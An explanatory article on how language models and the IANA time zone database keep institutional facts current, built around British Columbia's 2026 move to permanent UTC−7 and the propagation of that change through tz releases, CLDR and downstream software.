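# Keeping a language model's knowledge current when laws and other institutional facts change after training

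## What makes a fact institutional, and how a model comes to hold an old one

A language model is a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next word or part of a word. It learns to do this from a very large body of text, which its developers collect up to some date. The model also picks up facts from that text, including some that hold only because an authority has decided them, such as who heads a ministry, which tax rate applies, or what time it is in a given city. An authority can change such a fact overnight, but the trained model keeps giving the old value until somebody intervenes. That intervention is a kind of maintenance, much like updating a legal database or a table of time zones.

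Suppose a user asks a model whose training data ends before March 2026 to convert a time on 15 January 2027, 18:00 UTC (Coordinated Universal Time, the worldwide reference for local clocks), to Vancouver time. The rule in the model's training data puts Vancouver eight hours behind UTC in winter, which gives 10:00. The correct answer is 11:00, because the law now in force in British Columbia keeps the city seven hours behind all year. The wrong answer is a silent error, meaning that neither the user nor the people who maintain the model get any sign of it. Its subtraction is correct, and it reads just as it would have in 2025, when the old rule still applied. CP24's *B.C.'s new time zone could cause confusion, from calendars to medical appointments* (2026) reports a warning from information technology experts that the change could lead to missed surgeries, late deliveries and muddled meeting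 times. The experts were discussing the province's switch in general, but an hour's error has the same effect on a patient when a language model makes it as when any other program does.

The error is also easy to miss in testing, because it appears only for dates in the four or so winter months of each year, from November 2026 onwards. For 15 July 2027, the same model correctly gives 11:00, since the old summer rule and the new permanent one give the same time. It gives 10:00 for 15 January 2025, which is also right, and any repair must preserve that answer.

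### Facts that hold by decision

In *The Construction of Social Reality* (1995), the philosopher John Searle distinguished brute facts, which would hold without any human institution, from institutional facts, which exist only within one. His examples were that the sun is ninety-three million miles from the earth and that Clinton is president. Thirty years later the first is still true and the second is not, but a reader can't tell from the printed page alone which one has changed.

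On this account, institutional facts come from constitutive rules. A constitutive rule makes something possible, as the rules of chess make checkmate possible, whereas a regulative rule, such as "drive on the right", governs something people could do anyway. Constitutive rules have the form "X counts as Y in context C". In the Vancouver case, X is the instant 18:00 UTC on 15 January 2027, Y is "eleven in the morning", and C is the law that applies in Vancouver. The context matters because the same instant counts as noon in Cranbrook and some other towns in the province's southeast, which the Government of British Columbia's *B.C.'s new time zone (Pacific time)* (2026) lists as keeping Alberta's time at UTC−6. Searle argued that such facts are objective even though they rest on human agreement, so a model that gives 10:00 for Vancouver is wrong.

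A clock rule seems to qualify as an institutional fact, even on Searle's account. *Status functions and institutional facts* (Searle, 2015) ties every institutional fact to rights, duties and similar powers, and denies that driving on the right is an institution in the sense that property or marriage is. Setting clocks can look like the same sort of coordination, but legal time determines when a deadline passes or a poll closes. The bill that changed British Columbia's clocks, as the Legislative Assembly of British Columbia (2019) passed it, also had to replace the references to Pacific Standard Time in the province's Election Act.

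The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Institutions* raises an objection to Searle that matters more for maintenance. It argues that money needs no declaration, since shells or squirrel pelts are money as soon as people use them as a medium of exchange. That seems right, and facts that grow out of usage in this way are hard to keep current because they have no starting date and there is no office to ask about them. For maintenance, it is more useful to define institutional facts narrowly, as those that hold because a recognised authority has decided them. A maintainer can look up the decision, which is usually in writing.

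Unlike most facts, institutional facts change at a specific moment. When a law changes the clocks, the old rule is exactly right until the change and an hour out afterwards, whereas last year's measurement of a shrinking glacier is only slightly off. Under British Columbia's *Interpretation Act* (1996), which sets out how to read other statutes, a new provision begins at the start of the day it comes into force, and the provision it replaces ends at the same moment, so there is no overlap or gap. Similarly, when one legal instrument removes an official and appoints another, the first appointment ends when the second begins.

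The same Act shows why such a fact is never permanently settled. The legislature can amend or repeal any Act, even one from the same session, so the 11:00 answer for January 2027 depends on the law staying as it is until then. An Act can also name a commencement date earlier than the day it received assent, in which case it legally applies from that earlier date. Other Acts take effect long after they pass. The one that fixed British Columbia's clocks took effect more than six years after it passed because, as the Government of British Columbia (2026) explained when announcing the change, the province had wanted to move together with neighbouring American states.

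### Four dates for one change

A single change in the law therefore has several dates, and sources often give one without making clear which it is. Four of them need separating:

- **Enactment.** The legislature passed the British Columbia bill at third reading on 21 November 2019, and it became law that year. Its last section left the start to a later regulation.
- **Announcement.** The Attorney General's news release on the change is dated 2 March 2026, according to Courthouse Libraries BC's *Permanent Daylight Saving Time in BC* (2026).
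- **Legal effect.** The order printed in The British Columbia Gazette's *B.C. Reg. 20/2026* (2026) brought the Act into force on 9 March 2026. This is the effective date, the date from which the new rule applies.
- **First visible difference.** On 1 November 2026 clocks in most of the province would have gone back an hour, and did not, as Ali (2026), in *How some B.C. residents feel about permanent DST amid tech issues*, confirmed shortly afterwards.

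Confusing these dates produces different mistakes. Someone who assumed the 2019 Act took effect when it was enacted would have put Vancouver an hour ahead of its real time for seven winters, from 2019–20 to 2025–26. A model trained on news reports about the Act could make the same mistake, which is the reverse of an outdated answer because it applies a new rule too early. Someone who took 1 November 2026 for the effective date would get every clock reading right but be wrong about which law was in force that summer. Official sources can also conflict. The government's page on the new time zone gives 8 March as the effective date, a day before the date in the order. The discrepancy doesn't affect any clock reading, because summer time had already begun on 8 March under the old regulation, but a program comparing the two pages would find a contradiction.

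### Valid time and record time

Database researchers faced a version of this problem long ago. A company that stores salaries needs to know both when a raise took effect and when a clerk entered it, and early systems tended to confuse the two. In *A Taxonomy of Time in Databases*, Snodgrass and Ahn (1985) proposed separating three kinds of time, two of which matter here. Valid time is when a fact holds in the world. Record time, which specialists call transaction time, is when the database recorded the fact. *The Consensus Glossary of Temporal Database Concepts* (Jensen, Dyreson and colleagues, 1998) collects the field's agreed definitions of such terms.

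The two can come in either order and can be far apart. The published history of British Columbia's *Interpretation Act* lists a new definition of "nurse practitioner" that received assent in March 2021 but took effect from September 2020, and a 2014 change to the definition of "Rules of Court" that took effect from 1997. In the table, the database is the statute book in the first three rows and a language model in the last.

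| Fact | Valid from | On record from | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| British Columbia's general time is UTC−7 all year (statute book) | 9 March 2026 | 2 March 2026 | recorded a week ahead |
| New definition of "nurse practitioner" (statute book) | 1 September 2020 | 25 March 2021 | recorded almost seven months late |
| Amended definition of "Rules of Court" (statute book) | 21 April 1997 | 22 December 2014 | recorded more than seventeen years late |
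| British Columbia's general time is UTC−7 all year (model trained before March 2026) | 9 March 2026 | never | open until somebody changes the model |

Recording both when a rule applies and when it was entered lets us judge old answers fairly. A clerk who gave the earlier definition of a nurse practitioner in December 2020 was correct according to the record at the time, although the law now treats the newer definition as having applied that day. With only one date column, either the clerk's answer looks like a mistake or the retroactive change is lost.

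A trained model is roughly a database with no date columns. It has a value for Vancouver's winter time, but no field for when that value took effect, when it stopped applying, or when it entered the training data. The training text contains dates, and a model can often reproduce them, but nothing ensures that it attaches the right date to the right value when it answers.

### How the old value gets into the weights

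A model's weights are the numbers, often many billions of them, that determine how probable each continuation of a text is. During training, software feeds the model some text, compares its prediction of the next word with the actual next word, and adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual word more probable. When a statement recurs in many forms, training adjusts the weights in the same direction many times. The model therefore tends strongly to answer a question about Vancouver's winter time with "eight hours behind UTC". No single line in the model contains this rule, and the weights that produce the answer also help to produce others, so nobody can correct the fact as they would correct a cell in a spreadsheet.

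A model can also get facts from the prompt, the text it receives when asked a question. If the prompt includes the current section 26 of the *Interpretation Act*, which puts British Columbia seven hours behind UTC, the model can use it to answer. This works only while the text is in the prompt, so the next user, whose prompt lacks the statute, again gets an answer from the weights.

Far more text reflects the old rule than the new one. British Columbia changed its clocks twice a year for decades, and almost everything written in that time about winter hours in Vancouver assumes UTC−8, including travel guides, conversion tables, programming manuals and meeting invitations. Much of it never mentions the rule. For example, a page that puts Vancouver three hours behind Toronto in winter relies on the old rule, and it is now out of date even though Toronto's clocks follow the same rule as before.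 The gap is now two hours in winter and three in summer. *Permanent Daylight Saving Time means major changes in Canada* (Mersereau, 2026) describes it as two or three hours depending on the season. Hardly any of the older pages will ever be corrected. Text that treats UTC−7 as the settled winter rule began to accumulate only in March 2026, and nobody could write about living through such a winter until November.

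A training cutoff, the date after which a model's training data holds little or nothing, is therefore a poor guide to what the model will answer. If the cutoff is in the summer of 2026, the training data probably includes a few months of news and official notices about the new rule, but the model may still answer 10:00 because the older text outweighs them. The cutoff is also blurred, because people go on writing about events for years, so the months just before it are thinly covered. After release, the gap between the period the data describes and the period users ask about, known as temporal misalignment, grows for as long as the model is in use.

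An outdated answer differs from an invented one in how it can be detected and corrected. When a model makes up a court case, no document supports it, and asking again will often produce a different case. Thousands of documents that were correct when written support the 10:00 answer, and the model will probably repeat it every time. Checks that look for hesitation or inconsistency are therefore likely to do worse on outdated answers than on invented ones, and a check against older reference works will confirm the error. An invented fact should be removed, but an outdated one should be given an end date, because 10:00 is still the correct conversion for January 2025.

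### What can be done, from cheap to expensive

The easiest measure is to state the date. An operator can put today's date in the prompt, which gives the model some basis for treating January 2027 as beyond its data. An answer can also carry an as-of date, the date up to which it is known to hold. For example, the official online copy of the *Interpretation Act* opens with "This Act is current to March 10, 2026". Adding a warning takes a little more work, because somebody has to decide which answers need it. If every reply has one, users soon start skipping it.

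Looking the fact up, or retrieval, means fetching a document or a piece of data and placing it in the prompt before the model answers. This adds a search to each question and doesn't change the weights. Knowledge editing changes the weights so that the model gives a new answer about a chosen fact, without a full round of training. Whoever makes the edit then has to check that other answers haven't changed, including those about Washington and California, whose clocks match British Columbia's only from March to November. Further training on new documents can update many facts at once, but it requires the documents, computing time and a new round of tests, because any answer may have changed.

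This ranking is rough. A lookup uses resources on every question, while an edit mostly uses them once, so the order of those two could reverse for a fact that millions of people ask about. Retrieval, editing and further training all take the new value from a record somebody else has made, and if that record has the wrong offset or date, the model will get the same error.

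## How the time zone database records a change in the law

Most software takes its clock rules from one record, the time zone database, which programmers usually call tz or tzdb. It contains text files that give the past, present and expected future rules of local time for several hundred places, and programs that convert those files into a form computers can use. Phones, servers, calendars and programming languages all carry copies. Volunteers, rather than any government, maintain the database by reading what legislatures and cabinets have decided and writing it down. They describe the information as "by no means authoritative" in their README file, a copy of which Paeps (2026) added to the FreeBSD operating system in *import tzdata 2025c, 2026a and 2026b*. Someone who maintains facts for a language model is in much the same position, with no say over the facts and no right to advance notice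 of a change.

### From one programmer's server to IANA

Arthur David Olson, a programmer at the US National Institutes of Health, started the project in the 1980s. Paul Eggert, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, later took over most of the editing. A server at Olson's workplace hosted the files and the mailing list for about twenty-five years.

That arrangement broke down in the autumn of 2011. Astrolabe, which sells astrology software, sued Olson and Eggert for copyright infringement on 30 September. Astrologers need old clock rules to convert a recorded time of birth, and Astrolabe held rights in an atlas that the volunteers had used as a source for historical entries. Olson took the server and the list offline on 6 October. About a week later ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates the internet's domain names, took over the hosting through its registry,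 the Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA). Astrolabe withdrew the suit in February 2012 and conceded that nobody owns historical facts. No court had ruled on the question, so the main result was that the database no longer depended on one person's server.

### Who decides

Eliot Lear and Eggert had started drafting a succession plan before the lawsuit, because Olson was about to retire. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards, published the plan in February 2012 as RFC 6557, also known as BCP 175. HaikuPorts' *timezone_data* (2026), a software package description, cites BCP 175 as the database's management procedure.

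Under RFC 6557, a single coordinator decides what goes into the database and when to publish a release. The coordinator should take account of views on the mailing list, which anyone can join, but its members don't vote. The IETF's steering group appoints the coordinator, guided mainly by rough consensus on the list. A person who objects to a decision first tries to settle it with the coordinator, then raises it on the list, and as a last resort appeals to the steering group. Eggert has been coordinator since the handover.

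Under the procedure, a change to an existing entry should also reflect the consensus on the ground in the region. That consensus nearly always matches the law, since people set their clocks by the law, but the two differed in Lebanon in 2023.

The list's archive holds more than 7,500 discussions (IANA, 2026). Many start well before there is a change to record. On 22 May 2026, Tim Parenti, a regular contributor, opened a thread about Manitoba's public survey on clock changes, almost four months before the province decided. Outsiders also write in. In *B.C. Permanent Daylight Savings* (2026), one asks about the timeline for British Columbia after hearing from the software vendor Workday that its application would be fine if the database handled the change.

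### One change, from news report to release

British Columbia's new rule, for example, missed release 2026a, which came out late on 1 March 2026, hours before the province's announcement, and had to wait for the next one. On 2 March Olson, long retired from running the project, sent in the government's news release. Anyone could have done this, since according to the header of the North American data file, in FreeBSD's *tzdb data for North and Central America and environs*, readers who think they know better are welcome to edit the file and send in the result. Under the contributors' guide, submissions should have reliable sources that reviewers can check.

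Eggert then consulted the law and worked out, in a comment dated 7 March, that the province would change its clocks once but the name of its time twice. *Import tzdata 2026b* (Paeps, 2026) reproduces the comment with the rest of the edit. At 02:00 on 8 March, Pacific Standard Time gave way to Pacific Daylight Time. Twenty-one hours later, at midnight, a new standard time called Pacific Time began, with the clocks unchanged. The database stores the offset from UTC, the abbreviation and a marker for daylight saving separately, so Eggert had to decide all three.

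The comment stays in the file above the data it justifies, with the link to the news release, the contributors' names and the dates of their contributions. Programs skip it because each line begins with a hash sign. Contributors can also run "git blame" to see who last changed each line and in which edit, and the guide says to expect some justification there.

The contributor then tests the text by compiling it with a program called zic, printing the resulting clock changes with another called zdump, and running a set of automatic checks. According to the notes to release 2026c, one of these checks had stopped working in release 2025a, evidently without anyone noticing. After testing, the contributor sends the list a patch, a file showing which lines to remove and add, for others to review.

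A summary of the change goes into a file called NEWS, which lists changes to future timestamps, past timestamps, and code or commentary under separate headings. British Columbia's entry is under future timestamps, so the operator of a calendar service can tell that next winter's appointments need recalculating and last winter's don't.

The coordinator published release 2026b on 22 April, fifty-one days after the announcement. Release numbers consist of the year and a letter. Each file comes with a checksum and a digital signature so that recipients can confirm that nobody has altered it, and the release announcement identifies the exact version of the source files (IANA, 2026). According to the same announcement, the heading in NEWS mistakenly gave the new release the previous release's number. The correction went into the development version for 2026c, and the published files stayed as they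 were, because fixing them in place would have left two different sets of files in circulation under one number.

### The lines for Vancouver

Here is the entry as it stood in release 2026b, without its comments.

| Line in the file | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `Zone America/Vancouver -8:12:28 - LMT 1884` | Until 1884, local mean time, 8 hours 12 minutes 28 seconds behind UTC |
| `-8:00 Vanc P%sT 1987` | Until the start of 1987, UTC−8 with Vancouver's own summer-time rules |
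| `-8:00 Canada P%sT 2026 Mar 9` | Until 9 March 2026, UTC−8 with the general Canadian summer-time rules |
| `-8:00 1:00 PDT 2026 Nov 1 02:00` | Until 1 November 2026, UTC−8 plus one hour |
| `-7:00 - MST` | From then on, UTC−7 with no summer time |

After the name, each line gives the standard offset from UTC, the summer-time rules, the abbreviation and the date the line stops applying. The first offset comes from the city's longitude. The database places Vancouver at 123°07′ west, and the earth turns fifteen degrees an hour, so the sun reaches the city 8 hours, 12 minutes and 28 seconds after it reaches Greenwich.

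No line has a start date. Each begins when the one above it ends, so the entry can't contain a gap or an overlap. The *Interpretation Act* likewise leaves no gap or overlap between an old provision and its replacement. The last line has no end date because nobody has set one.

The words "Vanc" and "Canada" refer to groups of Rule lines elsewhere in the file. One line in the "Vanc" group is `Rule Vanc 1918 only - Apr 14 2:00 1:00 D`. In 1918 only, at 02:00 on 14 April, clocks went forward an hour and the letter D replaced the "%s" in the abbreviation, giving PDT. The current Canadian rule for spring is `Rule Canada 2007 max - Mar Sun>=8 2:00 1:00 D`. It has applied on the first Sunday on or after 8 March every year since 2007, and "max" means it has no final year. Because the rules are separate from the places, many Zone entries can share a group, and one entry can stop using it without affecting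 the others.

To convert 18:00 UTC on 15 January 2025, a program uses the third line, to which the Canadian rules add nothing in January, and returns 10:00. For 15 January 2027, it uses the last line and returns 11:00. Before the edit, the third line had no end date and covered both dates. Eggert added an end date and put the new rule underneath, so programs still return the old answer for old dates. The fourth line is a workaround for other software that delays the new rule's label until November without changing any clock reading.

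These dates all give valid time. The release numbers and edit history give record time, which matters when the volunteers learn of something late. According to IANA's *Time Zone Database Release 2026a* (2026), Moldova has changed its clocks at the same moment as the European Union since 2022, an hour later than the database had recorded. The old entry was wrong for about an hour twice a year, which probably explains why the correction took four years. Release 2025c, from December 2025, corrected Baja California's summer time for 1953 and for 1961 to 1975. Anyone who knows which release a computer had can work out what time it would have displayed and why.

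### The changes of 2026

In 2026, British Columbia was the first of several Canadian jurisdictions to stop changing clocks, and Morocco gave up its own clock arrangement in the same months. All the dates in the table are from that year.

| Place and new rule | Announced | Legal effect | In the data | First visible difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British Columbia, UTC−7 | 2 March | 9 March | 2026b, 22 April | 1 November |
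| Alberta, UTC−6 | April | 18 June | 2026c, 8 July | 1 November |
| Morocco, UTC+0 | by 8 July | 20 September | 2026c, 8 July | 20 September |
| Northwest Territories, UTC−6 | April | 21 August | comments in 2026c; in Ubuntu's copy by 5 November | 1 November |
| Manitoba, UTC−5 | 17 September | 31 October | in Ubuntu's copy by 5 November | 1 November |
| Ontario west of the 90th meridian, UTC−5 | 13 October | 1 November | shares Manitoba's entry | 1 November |

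The dates for Alberta and Morocco come from IANA's announcement of release 2026c (IANA, 2026), and the order of the Canadian announcements comes from The Weather Network's *Manitoba adopts permanent daylight time* (2026). Release 2026c came too early to include the later changes. *Ubuntu refreshes time zone data for Canadian clock changes* (Sneddon, 2026) reports that by 5 November Canonical, which publishes the Linux system Ubuntu, had distributed data with the new rules for Manitoba and the Northwest Territories. The article doesn't name a database release, and its date for Manitoba, 31 October, is a day earlier than in most news reports, much like the one-day disagreement over British Columbia.

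News coverage confirms the reports about Ontario. The Weather Network's *Parts of northwestern Ontario moving to permanent daylight time in November* (2026) covers the announcement. The change applied only to the part of the province on central time, so Thunder Bay would keep changing its clocks. The province promised to update its Time Act by 1 November, according to CTV News' *Parts of northwestern Ontario to stop changing clocks* (2026). NetNewsLedger's *Year-round UTC-5 rule now in force west of 90th meridian* (2026) confirmed on 9 November that the rule was in force.

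As in British Columbia, clocks in the other Canadian places were already on summer time, so the time they showed would not be affected before 1 November, whatever the legal date. The volunteers could therefore update the database after the laws took effect. Release 2026c came out twenty days after Alberta's law did so, and no clock was wrong in the meantime. Morocco had spent eight years an hour ahead of Greenwich Mean Time, as OMG! Ubuntu (2026) noted, and its clocks had to change on the effective date, so that update could not be delayed in the same way.

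### Entries that wait in comments

Governments don't make every change they announce, so the volunteers prepare for a change by writing the new lines into the file as comments. These lines have no effect until somebody deletes the hash signs in front of them.

The Northwest Territories had announced in April that it would follow Alberta, and an act of 2021 already allowed it to, but in June it still hadn't brought the change into force. Eggert therefore added two finished lines for Inuvik, a town in the territory's north, as comments under a note explaining when to use them, in a set of patches that opens with Parenti's *Update latest NWT commentary* (2026). The lines were still comments in 2026c. Because of this caution, anyone who installed 2026c in July needed another update before November to get Inuvik right.

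The volunteers were guarding against mistakes like the one that occurred with Alberta. The province's bill had received royal assent in May but still needed an order from the cabinet. On 11 June a contributor cited such an order by number, and a live entry with a legal date of 1 September went into the development version. Eggert removed it the next day, before any release included it, because the order concerned land titles. The number and the date had both looked plausible, and only reading the order could expose the mistake. The real legal date was 18 June, and the entry went live again in time for release 2026c.

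In a smaller case, the district board of British Columbia's East Kootenay region voted in March for UTC−7 all year. Two days after Chris Walton reported the vote to the list, the board was preparing to reopen the debate, and Eggert mentioned the possible change only in a comment. Cranbrook, the region's largest town, now keeps Alberta's time instead. A maintainer who had entered the change as fact would have had to remove it.

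### Abbreviations that no law supplies

A Zone line needs an abbreviation, and most of the 2026 laws did not provide a usable one. British Columbia's new "Pacific Time" would naturally be shortened to PT, but the database and the POSIX standard, which many operating systems follow, require at least three characters. Eggert asked the provincial government for advice and got no reply.

The comments discuss which abbreviation to use. PST would probably break software that assumes it means UTC−8, and PDT would imply that summer time was still in force. A bare "-07" is accurate but would look odd beside the abbreviations of neighbouring provinces. Eggert chose MST, for Mountain Standard Time, which Yukon and parts of northeastern British Columbia already used for the same offset. Alberta's bill also gave only an offset. The database uses CST there, the customary North American label for standard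 time at UTC−6, although the province calls its time "Alberta time", according to Winnipeg Free Press' *A quick look at where provinces and territories stand on time changes* (2026). *Update time zone data files to tzdata release 2026c* (Lane, 2026), which copied the data into the database system PostgreSQL, describes CST as an assumption made for lack of clarity.

In September, five months after release 2026b, British Columbia's Ministry of Citizens' Services said the province had begun using the abbreviation PCT, according to Global News' *B.C. to adopt new time zone code* (2026). The volunteers don't have to switch, because the database follows the law for offsets but common usage for abbreviations. The notes in IANA's *Time Zone Database Release 2026b* (2026) allow for a new abbreviation if one becomes popular across the areas that observe UTC−7, which include Yukon.

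The abbreviation MST has become more ambiguous because it could now also stand for Manitoba Standard Time. Global News' *Businesses adjust to darker mornings and schedules in new Manitoba Standard Time* (2026) uses that name for UTC−5, two hours ahead of MST in the Vancouver entry. A maintainer who wants an unambiguous record should store the place and the offset and not rely on the abbreviation.

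### Lebanon, March 2023

The volunteers sometimes have to publish a change before the official paperwork is available. Lebanon's clocks were due to go forward on the night of 25 to 26 March 2023. On 23 March the caretaker prime minister, Najib Mikati, announced a delay until the night of 20 to 21 April, which would let people fasting for Ramadan break their fast an hour earlier by the clock. Eggert published release 2023b with the new date that evening, California time.

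Much of the country refused to observe the delay. The education ministry, the Maronite Church and two television channels changed their clocks on the original night, and some critics argued that the delay was unlawful because the cabinet hadn't approved it. Beirut's airport listed two times for each departure. On 27 March Mikati gave way, and the government set the change for the night of 29 to 30 March. Release 2023c followed on 28 March with the same data as 2023a, which did not include the delay.

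The database has all of Lebanon on summer time from 26 March, although government offices kept winter time until 30 March. Eggert considered creating two zones for the country but concluded that this would cause more problems than it solved. Because so many clocks and computers had changed on the original date despite Mikati's announcement, the database keeps that date and mentions his delay only in a comment.

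The Northwest Territories' plan could stay in comments because the territory's clocks weren't due to differ for months. Lebanon's clocks were due to change in under three days, so either recording the delay in the data, as 2023b did, or leaving it in comments could have put the wrong time on people's phones. If the delay had held, a database that waited for a cabinet decision would have been wrong for nearly four weeks.

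### The complaint about notice

The project therefore asks governments to publish any change at least a year before it affects clocks, and to send in the text of the law so that volunteers can check exactly when the change takes effect. It can't enforce this, and no treaty obliges governments to report changes to it. Many distributors also wait for a release before they start preparing an update.

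None of the Canadian governments met that standard in 2026. British Columbia announced its change 244 days before the first visible difference, Manitoba 45 days before, and Ontario 19 days before. British Columbia could have named a date much earlier, because its law had existed since 2019. In March, Manitoba's premier was still saying his government was too busy to consider the subject.

Ontario had a reasonable defence for acting quickly, though. Kenora and its neighbours do much of their business with Manitoba and share health services with it. Had Ontario waited a year after Manitoba's decision, Kenora would have spent the winter an hour behind Winnipeg. Greg Rickford, the provincial minister for the area, told CBC News that health bodies had asked for a quick decision so that they could prepare, and for as few time zones as possible because of electronic medical records and appointments.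 One jurisdiction's change affects what is practical for the next, and if each had given a year's notice, some neighbours would have been on different times for a year or more. The volunteers can probably protect themselves best by watching for changes early, as they did with Manitoba's survey.

### The dispute over merged zones

The longest-running dispute on the mailing list is about how to record time before 1970, the year from which Unix computers count time. Under the project's guidelines, places whose clocks have agreed since 1970 need only one full entry between them, and the other names become links, or aliases, to it. For example, one line in the database's table lists twelve country and territory codes, including those of Ghana and Iceland, under Africa/Abidjan, the entry for Ivory Coast's largest city.

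A link replaces a place's whole time zone history, including the years before 1970, with that of another place. The default data links Iceland to Ivory Coast. Iceland was an hour behind Greenwich in the winters of the early 1960s and Ivory Coast was not, so a computer using that data converts a Reykjavik birth time from January 1960 incorrectly.

In 2021 Eggert proposed merging many more entries, including those for Oslo and Stockholm, which would become links to Berlin. The most prominent opponent was Stephen Colebourne, who led the design of Java's date and time library. He argued that users expect a name to carry its own country's history, that replacing Norway's past with Germany's was bound to offend people, and that a database so many systems depend on shouldn't discard existing data. Eggert replied that the existing arrangement was unfair, because several African countries had lost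 their separate entries years earlier while European countries with no better claim had kept theirs. Much of the older data was also unreliable and took work to maintain. It would not disappear, because the merged histories would move to a file called "backzone", which distributors can choose to include.

Release 2021b made only some of the merges, and 2022b completed them. Colebourne set up an alternative version, global-tz, that keeps the separate histories. Eggert's point about consistency seems fair, and the merges don't affect present-day clocks, but Colebourne had the better case on historical dates. Also, because each distributor decides whether to include backzone, two computers with the same release can give different local times for the same moment in 1960.

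A merged entry is also correct only as long as the places it covers keep the same time. America/Yellowknife, named after the capital of the Northwest Territories, is a link to Alberta's entry, so it took on Alberta's new rule with release 2026c in July, six weeks before the territory's own change became law. Inuvik, in the same territory, has its own entry, which still had the old rule, so for those six weeks the database listed the two towns as an hour apart for the coming winter. The territory did follow Alberta, but if it had changed its mind, as Parenti warned in June, Yellowknife would have needed its own entry again.

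## How a correct record still reaches users late or wrong

Release 2026b of the time zone database included Vancouver's new rule on 22 April 2026, 193 days before any clock in the city depended on it. But most people's devices use copies of the database in operating systems, programming languages, phones and applications, and each copy stays the same until somebody updates it. Clocks and calendars can therefore still be wrong months after the database is corrected.

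### From text file to phone

Several people have to act before a new rule reaches a user. If one of them doesn't, what the user sees depends on which copy of the record is out of date.

| Copy | Who has to act | What a user sees if nobody does |
|---|---|---|
| Compiled zone files | Whoever packages the data and runs the compiler | The old rule, or an outdated label |
| Operating system | Its publisher, then the owner or administrator who installs the update | Clocks an hour slow from 1 November |
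| CLDR and ICU, which supply the names of times | The Unicode Consortium, then each product that includes them | The right time under a misleading name |
| Language package | The package's maintainers, then each program's developers | One program an hour out on a computer that is otherwise right |
| Database server | Its developers, then the administrator | Conversions by the old rule |
| Phone | The manufacturer, then the owner, who may have to restart it | Display and alarms an hour out |
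| Calendar | The provider, then the organiser of each meeting | Events booked earlier appear an hour late |

Programs read time zone data from binary files that the zic compiler produces, and an old compiler can produce a faulty file from correct new data. In its notes to release 2026b, IANA warned that zic from releases 2023d to 2026a would, by default, turn the new Vancouver entry into a file that violates the format's standard. Some programs that read such a file miss the label change on 1 November. IANA knew of none that got the offset wrong, and a compiler option avoids the problem.

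Operating systems vary in how quickly they pass on a release. Oracle's changelog shows that it added release 2024b to its Linux package on 7 January 2025, about four months after it came out. It added 2025a two weeks later, within days of its publication. Release 2024b had changed the form of the data and needed two extra patches, which may explain the delay. Ubuntu's publisher sent 2026c to every supported version back to 16.04. Without that update, a computer would keep applying the old rules (OMG! Ubuntu, 2026). Windows had put Vancouver and Los Angeles in a single zone, so Microsoft had to create a new one. SmarterTools' *British Columbia and Permanent Daylight Savings Time* gives the timetable as September for Windows 11 and October for other versions.

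One computer can hold several copies of the time zone database, of different ages. Python programmers can install the data as a package, in which release 2026b is numbered 2026.2, according to NewReleases' *pypi tzdata 2026.2* (2026). The PostgreSQL database server also comes with a copy, although many Linux distributors configure it to use the operating system's. Broadcom's SiteMinder software uses the operating system's time zone data, according to the company's *Time zone change for British Columbia (BC), Canada*, so an administrator has only one copy to check.

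A correction passes through more intermediate copies before it reaches large business applications. Eggert told a University of British Columbia employee who had asked the mailing list about Workday that the database had contained the new rule since April. He added in *B.C. Permanent Daylight Savings* that Workday runs on Azul's version of Java, and that, judging by past delays, the fix might not reach that version until about March 2027. OpenJDK, the free version, had incorporated 2026b by 30 April. Eggert suggested asking Workday for the exact patches to each component, which was sound advice because a vendor's general assurance doesn't establish that anyone has updated the copies in between.

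### A deliberate error about the date

Releases 2026b and 2026c both contain a date that the volunteers know is legally wrong. British Columbia's law took effect on 9 March and Alberta's on 18 June, but in the data both provinces stay on daylight saving time until 02:00 on 1 November.

The reason lies in CLDR, a collection of names and formats in more than 100 languages that the Unicode Consortium publishes. Nearly all phones and computers use it, often through the ICU code library. CLDR ignores the database's abbreviations. It puts Vancouver in a group called Pacific and uses the database's daylight saving marker (1 during summer time, 0 otherwise) to choose between that group's names. Eggert's draft set the marker to 0 from 9 March, when the new standard time began. Phones would then have labelled Vancouver's time "Pacific Standard Time" all summer and Los Angeles's "Pacific Daylight Time",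 although clocks in the two cities would have shown the same time.

In *Request to delay America/Vancouver tm_isdst transition until November* (2026), Robert Bastian, writing for the CLDR and ICU committees, asked the volunteers on 6 March not to change the marker until November. He said that new zone data reaches most major systems almost at once, while new CLDR data takes weeks or months. Eggert answered that zone data was also slow to reach many devices, and that "Pacific Standard Time" was close enough for most people. Parenti called choosing names by the marker brittle, and noted that Yukon's marker had switched back and forth in 2020 without complaints. Bastian replied that the Vancouver change affected about a hundred times as many people. Another contributor, Robert Elz, noted that no clock would differ before November, so there was no hurry. Eggert agreed to the delay on 7 March.

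This seems the right decision, because "Pacific Standard Time" has long meant UTC−8, and someone who read it on a phone in Vancouver in July could easily have converted a time wrongly. The drawback is that the data has daylight saving in force for 237 days in Vancouver and 136 in Alberta after the law had ended it, and gives a standard offset an hour too low for the same periods. A program that only needs the time is unaffected. The volunteers also documented the error, its cause and the condition for removing it in the release notes. In a message in the list's archive (IANA, 2026), one of them reported writing to the office of Alberta's lieutenant governor to suggest 1 November as the legal date, so that the law would match the data, but without success.

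CLDR version 48.2, published on 17 March, contained a partial fix before most people received the workaround. It could handle Vancouver's new standard time, but Eggert learned this only in July, when Bastian told him. The original 2026b notes wrongly attributed the limitation to version 48.2, and the Python package contained the same mistake. Systems that had skipped 48.2 still needed the workaround, so 2026c kept it and extended it to Alberta. A contributor also noticed that 48.2 bypassed the database by hard-coding Vancouver's offsets as −8 and −7 in CLDR itself, which would require another correction in version 49.

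Unicode released CLDR 49 on 22 October. The *CLDR 49 Release Note* (2026) lists updated time zone data but doesn't mention British Columbia. CP24 reported that IANA had also added Manitoba and the Northwest Territories by the end of that month, but it is unclear whether that update removed the workaround. Removing it now would affect only timestamps from the summer of 2026.

### The appointment that moves

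Even a timely update can introduce an error. Suppose that in February 2026 a clinic in Vancouver booked a patient for 10:00 on 15 January 2027. Its software converted the appointment to UTC using the time-zone rule then in its data, and saved only the UTC time.

| Booking for 10:00 | Saved as | Shown before the update | Shown after the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made before the update | 18:00 UTC | 10:00 | 11:00 |
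| Made after the update | 17:00 UTC | – | 10:00 |

The patient arrives at 10:00, but the clinic expects them at 11:00. The software may also accept a second patient for 10:00, which now looks free, and refuse one for 11:00. A server that nobody has updated still shows the booking at 10:00, because it uses the same outdated rule to convert the time in both directions. But a reminder set for the saved moment would go out at 11:00 actual local time.

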